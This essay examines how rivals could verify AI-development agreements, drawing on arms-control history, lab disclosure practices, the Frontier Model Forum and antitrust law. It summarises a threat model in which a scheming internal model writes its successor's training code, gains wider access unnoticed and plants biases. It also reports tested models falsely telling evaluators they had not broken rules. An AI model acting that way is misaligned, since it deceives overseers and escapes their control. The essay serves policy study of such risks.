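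The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its weapons programme soon after signing it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1973–74 that presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and also did real civilian work. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and later said that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 employees and the whole programme about 60,000. These are one insider's estimates, but later histories also describe a programme with tens of thousands of employees.

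The programme was nearly exposed in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but they couldn't visit the city, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was able to investigate. In 1994 it reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

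The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat's founding, and described the programme. Britain and the United States then pressed Soviet leaders in private and obtained visits to several sites in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to further visits, but that arrangement broke down within a few years. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the inspectors.

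In 1986, while the programme was still running, the convention's members agreed to exchange information every year on high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In 1991 they added vaccine factories, defence research and past weapons programmes. The exchange has given governments a picture of declared laboratories and a basis for asking each other questions. In 1992 Russia used it to declare past offensive work, although other governments thought the declaration incomplete.

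But the exchange did not expose the Soviet programme, because the Soviet Union left its weapons work out of the reports it filed in the late 1980s. Nobody verifies the reports, and there is no set penalty for a false or missing one. Fewer than half of the members filed in a typical year until the early 2020s, when participation reached about half. A missing report is therefore weak evidence of concealment, since many governments simply don't do the paperwork.

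### Why states refuse inspections

Inspectors could have measured the Bismarck or taken samples at Biopreparat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse inspections because monitoring thorough enough to expose cheating can also reveal secrets that help the other side in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another watches. In each period, the secret effort succeeds with probability p. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability q. Cheating doesn't pay if

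d[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − k.

Here S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, G is the cheater's gain if it gets the weapon, k is the cost of trying, and d is the discount factor. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that d = 0.99, p = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1. The chance of detection must then be at least 44% per period, or at least 67% if the gain, G, rises to 80. If spies and satellites can't detect violations that often, the agreement needs inspections.

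The second condition is that inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack or start building weapons itself, because then the monitored state can't safely allow them. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies both conditions. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however large the gain from cheating.

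They use this to explain why the interwar powers limited warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships were huge and took years to build, so spies could count them. But civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspections could have settled what they were producing. Britain opposed inspections partly because its military stocks were dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out. So a state may refuse inspectors because it is weaker than others think.

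The British Admiralty was too confident when it wrote in 1932 that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage but that "large excess would be readily detected". Spies easily learned that Germany was building a battleship, but they couldn't establish that it was a fifth too heavy, and the Yamato's excess was far larger. Coe and Vaynman's explanation works well for the number of ships but less well for their size.

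The biological convention is harder for the theory to explain. Outsiders couldn't reliably detect a weapons programme, because a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) can make vaccine or anthrax. Inspections thorough enough to distinguish the two would have exposed defence research and commercial secrets. The theory therefore predicts no agreement, but governments signed one. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it had less to lose from a weak treaty. Coe and Vaynman also count an agreement as a deal only if nobody arms under it, and by that definition Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union never had one.

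Later negotiations fit the theory better. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put security and business secrets at risk.

Refusing inspection can also make an innocent state look guilty. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for Saddam's life, since the office that had hidden the weapons also ran his personal security and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

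Better-designed inspections can check compliance while revealing fewer secrets. For the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a Soviet factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A third party could also see everything and report only whether a state was complying. The state would have to trust that party, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows how easily a state can lose that trust.

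### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI has the features that made aircraft and biology hard to control by treaty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones. The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve customers, and a model that helps design drugs may also help design pathogens. The gains from cheating could also be large, especially if a stronger model speeds up work on the next one.

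The trade-off also applies to companies. To confirm that company A isn't training a stronger model, an inspector may have to see A's code, experiments and plans, which company B would like to have. If A refuses, B can't tell whether A is hiding a model, protecting a trade secret or trying not to look weak. An auditor who reports only whether A is within the limit would serve the same purpose as the sensor at the factory gate.

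The naval comparison works best for hardware. Large data centres, like battleships, are expensive and hard to hide completely, though rival states may still try. The Bismarck was under construction for four years before it entered service, so Britain had time to respond even to a false report, but a developer could train and deploy a model in months. The agreement between A and B could not survive a lag anywhere near five years, let alone 15.

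Warships also have to go to sea, where others can see them, whereas an AI model can do valuable work without ever leaving the company. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is a closer parallel, and it suggests that leaks may not expose a secret AI project quickly. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet its scale stayed hidden until a defector revealed it. AI employees can resign, talk to journalists or join a rival much more easily than Soviet scientists could, which should shorten the delay, but someone who knows about the project may still not speak in time.

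Algorithmic improvements are harder to observe than ships. A better training method may be a few pages of code, with no visible sign comparable to an overweight ship sitting lower in the water. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, a thesis on American intelligence assessments of Japan between 1920 and 1941, finds that they were highly accurate about its industrial position but flawed about its tactics and technology. Similarly, a government or company could count a rival's chips correctly but misjudge what they can do.

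## Models and methods that AI companies kept from partners and rivals

The navies of the 1930s had a treaty that listed what they had to report, but AI companies have mostly had no such obligation to each other. Some laws now require them to tell governments about risks from internal use, but rivals usually learn about an internal model when its owner announces it. Microsoft has been in a stronger position because its contract with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, yet the two companies still argued over what OpenAI had to hand over.

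### How far internal models run ahead

A detection lag includes only the time when people outside a company do not know that a model exists, not the time when they know about it but cannot use it.

In 2025, rivals learned about an experimental OpenAI mathematics model well before they could test it. Contestants at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, sat the exams on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that the model had reached gold-medal level on the same problems. In late August, Delaney and Acharya wrote that OpenAI would not release the model for months, although it had launched GPT-5 earlier that month. The exam dates don't show how long OpenAI had already had the model, so rivals could have learned about it days or months after OpenAI built it.

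Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but METR, an outside organization, had already evaluated an early version in March. The model was therefore at least some weeks old when the public heard of it.

OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model of 2026 is harder to date. In September, OpenAI announced that the model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October, it published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The number of manuscripts suggests that OpenAI's researchers had been using the model for a while, but these dates don't show for how long.

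Stix and colleagues collected some older cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates people's voices, in late 2022 and announced it in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023.

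| Model | Existed by | Announced or released | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early chatbot | May 2022 | March 2023 | Up to 10 months |
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| Voice Engine | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | More than a year |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | At least 3 days; start date unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | April 2026 | Weeks at least |
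| OpenAI's 2026 mathematics model | Unknown | September 2026 | Unknown |

These examples can't establish a typical lag. Most of the dates come from the companies, which choose what to reveal and when, so the longest gaps may be missing. The examples also leave out tools that a company never meant to sell. Delaney and Acharya mention Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its own private data and gives only to its engineers. Stix and colleagues mention a Meta system that writes software tests for Instagram and Facebook, which outsiders know about because Meta's researchers published a paper on it.

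Still, some lags have lasted six months or more, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the agreement between A and B could survive a lag of at most six months. An agreement that relied on companies announcing models at their usual pace would therefore be fragile.

All the cases in the table look like ordinary delay. OpenAI and Anthropic had not promised their rivals an earlier announcement of these models. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had GPT-4 months before the public did.

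### Why companies hold models back

Safety testing explains some of the delay. OpenAI used its early version of Voice Engine for safety research, and Stix and colleagues praise the company for its caution. Testing is a reason to delay a release, but it doesn't require secrecy. OpenAI, for example, announced its olympiad model long before it was ready to sell the model.

Another reason for secrecy is the risk of theft. Delaney and Acharya describe a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's models. A company that keeps quiet about a new model may attract fewer thieves, but it still has to protect the model. The research organisation RAND grades AI companies' security from level 1, enough to deter hobbyists,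 to level 5, which should stop the world's best attackers. Google described its precautions for Gemini 2.5 as in line with level 2. If that is typical, a government with good hackers could learn about an internal model before the developer's partners do.

Running costs are a stronger reason to keep some models in-house than others. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per question to run, so running costs alone were a poor reason to withhold it. A model that reasons for hours about one problem is much more expensive to offer to millions of people, and it takes up chips that the company's researchers could use.

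In future, competition will probably be the main reason companies withhold models. Companies currently release models often, partly because their rivals do. But if a model can do the work of AI researchers, selling access to it would help competitors catch up. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, a gain that might make the income from selling access look small. Safe Superintelligence has said that its first product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, so everything it builds before then will probably stay inside the company.

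### Apollo Research on the risks of internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that the version of a model used inside an AI company can be more dangerous than the version customers use. It was written mostly by staff at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Without deliberate limits, an internal model with access to the company's code might be able to change the software that trains or monitors it. Companies have less commercial reason to fix an internal model's faults, since customers never see them.

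One of the two dangers Stix and colleagues concentrate on is loss of control through a scheming model, which secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A company might use such a model to write the training code for its successor. Engineers might check every change at first, but the model would write code faster than they could read it, so they would start to approve changes with less scrutiny. The model could then gain access to more computers and more of the company's systems without anyone noticing. Delaney and Acharya add that it could introduce subtle biases into its successors, and that these biases would grow worse with each generation.

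The second danger comes from people, because a company whose internal AI research speeds up sharply could gain enormous economic and political power before any government notices. Stix and colleagues fear that this could undermine democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly.

They acknowledge that much of this is speculative, and in 2025 they found no public evidence about what permissions companies give their internal models. That gap is partly due to secrecy and does not show that companies are careless. The scenarios are best treated as reasons to investigate further.

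Their proposals are for the companies themselves and draw on how other industries handle dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides before anyone sells them. A company would test a model for scheming before its own staff used it, and would limit who had access. One team would manage internal use and a separate board would supervise it. The company would also send details of the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies, and plan with governments for emergencies. In return, governments might help with energy supplies and security.

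Stix and colleagues do not name rival companies among the recipients, so their plan would do more to protect the public from A's hidden model than to inform B about it.

### What Microsoft could see at OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It also had rights to OpenAI's software. According to Semafor's *Microsoft's star AI chief peers into OpenAI's code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024), Mustafa Suleyman was using those rights to study the secret algorithms behind models like GPT-4. Suleyman ran Microsoft's own AI work and had co-founded DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals. The Lokmat Times relayed a Wall Street Journal report that only a few Microsoft teams could see OpenAI's code and model weights.

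A few months later, Suleyman found that this arrangement had limits. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a step-by-step reasoning model, in September 2024. On a video call that autumn, he asked OpenAI's staff to explain how o1 worked, according to *Microsoft's AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI* in The Information. He was annoyed that OpenAI hadn't given Microsoft documentation on how it had programmed the model to reason this way. The account comes from someone who was on the call and two other Microsoft employees who heard about it afterwards.

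A New York Times report describes what may be the same call. According to Beebom's *Microsoft AI Chief Apparently Yelled at OpenAI Employees; Cracks Starting to Appear?*, which summarises the report, Suleyman yelled at an OpenAI employee because he thought OpenAI was sharing new technology with Microsoft too slowly. OpenAI's staff complained that Microsoft engineers had downloaded important software without following the agreed procedure.

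OpenAI withheld information about o1 from its partner Microsoft, but Microsoft knew the model existed, could test its behavior and knew which documents it was missing. Whether OpenAI broke the contract depends on exactly what it had to hand over and how quickly.

Microsoft supplied much of the computing power but still had to ask how the new method worked. The secret didn't last long. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar reasoning model and described its training. Rivals can sometimes work out a method themselves once they know it works.

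In 2025 OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, whose AI coding tool competed with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Kobie, in *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*, writes that OpenAI wanted to stop Microsoft from seeing information about Windsurf, although their existing contract would have given Microsoft access. The purchase later fell through. OpenAI was openly trying to change the terms, so this wasn't concealment either, but it shows why a broad duty to share information becomes harder to keep once the partners sell competing products.

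### The clause about artificial general intelligence

The contract also gave OpenAI a reason to exaggerate its progress. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board decided that OpenAI had created artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the contract defined as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. These research rights also covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use, which usually stay hidden.

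If OpenAI had claimed AGI too early, the expert panel could have rejected the claim, but the panel would have had nothing to examine if OpenAI had a much stronger model and kept quiet about it.

The companies dropped the clause in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however far the technology advances. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" (the article appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, 2026). *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described the partnership in July as revised again, but Microsoft had already given up exclusivity in the April deal.

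Another change in April matters more for disclosure. OpenAI said it was winding down the transfer of frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. If "research" still means what it meant in October, Microsoft is losing its right to OpenAI's newest methods and internal-only models. Microsoft had one of the strongest known rights to see a frontier developer's internal work. It gave up much of that right in exchange for secure access to products, which it apparently valued more than knowing what OpenAI would build next.

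The arrangement's record on the five questions is mixed. It covered a lot of information, including code, weights and, until the wind-down, research methods. Only a small group at Microsoft received the most sensitive parts, and the o1 dispute suggests that the two companies disagreed about how soon that group should get them. Microsoft could check some of what it received by reading and running the code, which is more than most partners can do, but it couldn't easily tell whether OpenAI had left something out. If OpenAI withheld information, Microsoft could complain, renegotiate or sue, but each of these would have put a valuable business relationship at risk.

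### The Bing test that bypassed the safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the board's procedures date to 2021 and involved reviewing powerful models before their first release, including searching for unexpected capabilities. It lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made the test public in the New York Times in June 2024 (Roose, 2024). He had heard that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the system more widely.

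Microsoft at first denied this. A spokesman said in the original version of the article, which the NZ Herald also published, that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that Microsoft had found "after more research" that Bing did run a small trial with an early version of GPT-4. He confirmed that the board hadn't reviewed the trial beforehand and said that the board approved it later.

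There had been earlier hints. Fortune (2023) found a complaint about a Bing chatbot called Sydney dated 23 November 2022, months before Microsoft launched the new Bing. When journalists asked about Sydney in early 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. This may have been true of the first tests, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that a later test had used GPT-4. In March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had confirmed the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks. Microsoft did not publicly admit to the Indian trial until June 2024, about 18 months after the complaint.

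OpenAI's own directors were also poorly informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says that chief executive Sam Altman didn't tell them about the Indian test. In winter 2022 he told them that the joint safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. This account relies on insiders, and the summary doesn't establish whether Altman lied or was mistaken.

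The Indian test is the clearest case of one partner acting without telling a body that was supposed to know. Microsoft admitted that the board hadn't reviewed the test, so this no longer depends on Kokotajlo's word. It is less certain whether anyone meant to bypass the board. Someone at Microsoft must have known which model Bing was using, but may not have known that a small trial needed approval. The spokesman's first answer could have been a lie, or he could have been repeating what colleagues told him.

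The board was weak in either case. It seems to have relied on the companies to submit their models, and users noticed the problem before the board did. As far as is publicly known, Microsoft faced no consequences within the partnership for skipping the review. Without consequences, a company that expects to be approved later has little reason to wait.

### Rivals without a contract

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI could hardly apply that test without knowing what its rivals had built in private, and the charter includes no way to find out.

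*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, September 2026) reported that the two companies had abandoned a plan to test each other's models after negotiations had reached the contract stage. The deal might have given each company direct evidence of the other's capabilities, depending on which models it covered. Ehsan sees the collapse as a sign of a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. One failed negotiation is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since both companies had already signed a narrower agreement to share information about AI risks.

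## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The narrower agreement comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in March 2025 all six members agreed to share certain information about AI risks. The agreement resembles the arrangement between A and B in that rivals use it to send each other safety findings.

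### What the members share

The launch text, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure. A member might share a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) or a case of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
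- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission. A member might share who the attackers are, how they work or what traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. The Forum's examples are helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, and model autonomy.

Only Forum members receive information shared under the agreement. The Forum began by sharing material that companies had already published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI reported on the threats it had found, the Forum notified researchers doing similar work at the other companies. It has since set up confidential channels, with legal rules to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. In its public accounts, the Forum doesn't explain whether a report goes to every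 member or how quickly it arrives.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety tests and plans for handling incidents; planning a stronger model is not among them. In principle, this stops B from using A's disclosures to race, but managers at B who learn that A is ahead will still know this when they set next year's training budget. If they raised the budget, A would struggle to prove why.

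In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, meaning questions in biology or cybersecurity that a researcher or an attacker might ask. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. These claims are plausible, but the Forum gives no figures, and none of its examples involves a member telling the others about a newly discovered capability.

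Some important developers are outside the agreement. The six members the Forum named in May 2026 didn't include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also called xAI) or any Chinese company. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers. Until it does, B could learn everything the members know and still be surprised by a company outside the Forum.

### Whether a member must report a new model

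The launch announcement lists "capabilities of concern" as the category the agreement covers and describes the sharing as narrow in scope. Its opening is broader, describing an agreement to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI", and A's secret model in March would certainly be a capability advance. *FMF Information Sharing*, a later page from the Frontier Model Forum, introduces the agreement using "capabilities of concern", so the Forum seems to have dropped a loose phrase rather than narrowed the agreement.

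The two phrases cover different things. A model far better at mathematics than its predecessor is a major advance, but might not have any ability on the Forum's list of dangers. A model that can do AI research on its own might fall under model autonomy, depending on how members read the term.

The Forum's public descriptions don't mention any duty for members to report a capability, even one that is clearly on the list. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, writes that it "enables signatories to share" information, and mentions no deadline. Training runs, compute, internal deployment and development plans don't appear in any of the three categories. The contract could contain duties that the Forum hasn't described, but a firm duty to report would be odd in an agreement the Forum calls voluntary.

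So if A and B had been members, A could have kept every promise in the agreement and still hidden its model from March to September. It might even have had a new reason to hold back safety findings, because reporting a serious flaw that appeared only in the new model could reveal that the model existed.

The Forum also describes no way to check a report and no penalty for a false or missing one. It defends the voluntary approach by distinguishing information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies a government after something has gone wrong, often because the law requires it. The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust, and that companies would share less with each other if they feared punishment, lawsuits or "competitive disadvantage", or if joining the Forum triggered duties to report to regulators.

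The argument for keeping disclosure voluntary works well for jailbreaks. A company that expects a fine for admitting a weakness will probably keep quiet, and then nobody else can fix the same weakness. The argument works much less well for capability gains, because a developer would put itself at a competitive disadvantage by telling a competitor about its new model. A voluntary system will tend to miss the facts that companies have the most to lose by revealing.

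### Sharing against a common opponent

In April 2026, three members of the Forum, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were sharing information through it to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This also served their commercial interests. The competitors used adversarial distillation, in which the copier trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, against the owner's terms of service.

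The report relies on people familiar with the matter and doesn't reveal how much the companies shared. Still, it is easy to see why they would cooperate on this but not on their own progress.

Suppose A notices that a group of accounts is copying its model and blocks them. The copier can move to B. If A warns B and B blocks the accounts too, both companies are better off, because the copier would have used the models' answers to compete with both. B learns from the warning which accounts to look for, but little about what A's best model can do. B can also check the warning against its own records, so it would soon detect a false one. A gains nothing by waiting, since the copier may switch accounts within days.

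News that A has a stronger model is different in each of these respects. Sharing it helps B partly by putting A at a disadvantage. The news reveals what A can do, and B has no records of its own to check it against. The longer A keeps the model secret, the further ahead A can get.

The April cooperation is weak evidence about disclosure in general. The companies were protecting their income and their lead over Chinese rivals, as well as any safeguards that a copied model might lack. They showed that competitors can exchange sensitive information quickly when their interests align, but a disclosure commitment has to work even when those interests conflict.

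### Testing each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct approach, in which each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's released models. They ran the tests through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send questions to a model and collect the answers. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They published the results in August.

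Mint summarises two of the findings. Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by falsely telling them that the models had not broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. The second finding applied more to GPT-4o than to o3, so a single verdict on each company would be misleading. The companies also used different tests, so they are hard to rank.

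The exercise was a useful check on released products, because a company designs its tests around the failures it expects and a rival may look for others. But it did little to expose hidden progress. The tests didn't include GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in the same month the results came out. OpenAI had almost certainly been working with GPT-5, or something close to it, while Anthropic was testing older models.

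In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a legally binding version. Under the main terms, given in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and keep none of the other's data. *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, Wallstreetcn's short Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the terms excluded unreleased models.

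News outlets disagreed about whether the deal was still being negotiated. Rai and Mint both described ongoing negotiations. But the original article, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, places the idea in "the recent past", before the year's security incidents at OpenAI. Wallstreetcn likewise dates the lawyers' discussions to earlier in 2026. Ehsan, mentioned in the previous section, relays a podcast's statement that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. A podcast relayed by an investment site is weak evidence, but it fits the original article better than the reports of ongoing negotiations do. By early October, neither company appeared to have announced a signed agreement.

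Musk has since proposed a similar idea, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Ehsan suggests two reasons why companies might still refuse. One is distillation, because a tester who can send a model thousands of questions could use the answers to copy it. The promise to keep no data addresses this, but the company being tested would have trouble checking that the promise was kept.

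The other reason is legal liability. If B warns A in writing that a model is dangerous and A releases it anyway, people harmed by the model can use the warning in court. Musk thought the liability "would be enormous". This would make companies reluctant to sign, but those that did would have a strong reason to heed a rival's warning. The Forum's agreement appears to lack this incentive.

Even with a signed deal, B would not have learned between March and September about the new model that A's engineers were using, because B could have tested only the product that A was selling.

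### Why a promise to slow down may be illegal

Rivals that want to go further, by exchanging development plans or agreeing to hold back, face limits under competition law. In the United States, the main limit is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms.

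Holland & Knight, a law firm, warned in 2026 that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing to offer customers less advanced products than they could have built. If the court applied the per se rule, even a compelling safety reason probably wouldn't make the agreement legal.

Arguing that an agreement improves safety may not help much under the rule of reason either. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that it banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court replied that judges applying the rule of reason consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. AI companies would therefore need to show that slowing down improved competition, perhaps by giving customers products they could trust.

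A company can slow down on its own without breaking section 1, which requires an agreement. It can also share some kinds of information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026) separates technical safety information from topics closer to business strategy. Together with Holland & Knight's analysis, it suggests roughly this scale of risk:

| What A does with B | Likely legal position |
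|---|---|
| Reports an attacker, a jailbreak or a defence | Usually low risk |
| Shares results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Depends on the details, since results may also reveal how good A's product is |
| Shares release dates, training budgets or development plans | Higher risk, because each company could use them to adjust its own strategy |
| Agrees to train or release models more slowly | Highest risk, and possibly illegal per se |

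Development plans are sensitive because knowing them can let a competitor delay its own models. If developer A knows that developer B won't train a stronger model before the autumn, A can safely go on selling its old one, and customers wait longer for a better model. But a successful slowdown would work the same way. B can safely hold back only if it is confident that A is holding back too, and competition law is meant to stop rivals from giving each other that confidence.

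A and B's January agreement would fall into the last row of the table. If a court found it illegal, B probably couldn't sue A for breaking it, and so would lose one of the few penalties it might have had against A. Customers could sue both companies and, if they won under US antitrust law, could recover three times their losses.

This risk is now real. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reported in September that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Their complaint is built from the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company wouldn't wait for a waiver. Public support for the same policy doesn't prove that the companies agreed to anything,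 and the case may fail. But company lawyers now have a reason to discourage executives from describing their plans in public.

### What existing law protects

The clearest official antitrust guidance concerns cybersecurity. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. They were referring to technical details such as attack signatures, not prices, output or business plans. Most of what Forum members say they have shared looks similar to those technical details. The guidance doesn't settle whether companies may exchange information about capabilities or release dates.

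The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. It requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the companies notify the government. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to use it for a joint safety project. But the act generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts the partners' other research, so it probably wouldn't cover a promise not to train a stronger model. Holland & Knight describes the protection as partial.

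Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business-review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said in September 2026 that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". According to Mondaq, the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Neither a letter nor guidance would stop a private lawsuit, although a court might find them persuasive.

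Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The bill would give the Forum's current work stronger legal protection and perhaps extend it. The article does not mention any provision covering an agreement to slow down.

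A person familiar with the matter said in mid-September that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The exemption's position was uncertain, and Claims Journal gave any AI proposal a slim chance of passing before the end of 2026.

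People who disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption often have different activities in mind. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could coordinate on safety without one. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thinks the law already permits legitimate safety work. But Koenig reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). These positions are compatible if the law already allows companies to share jailbreaks but prohibits a joint slowdown.

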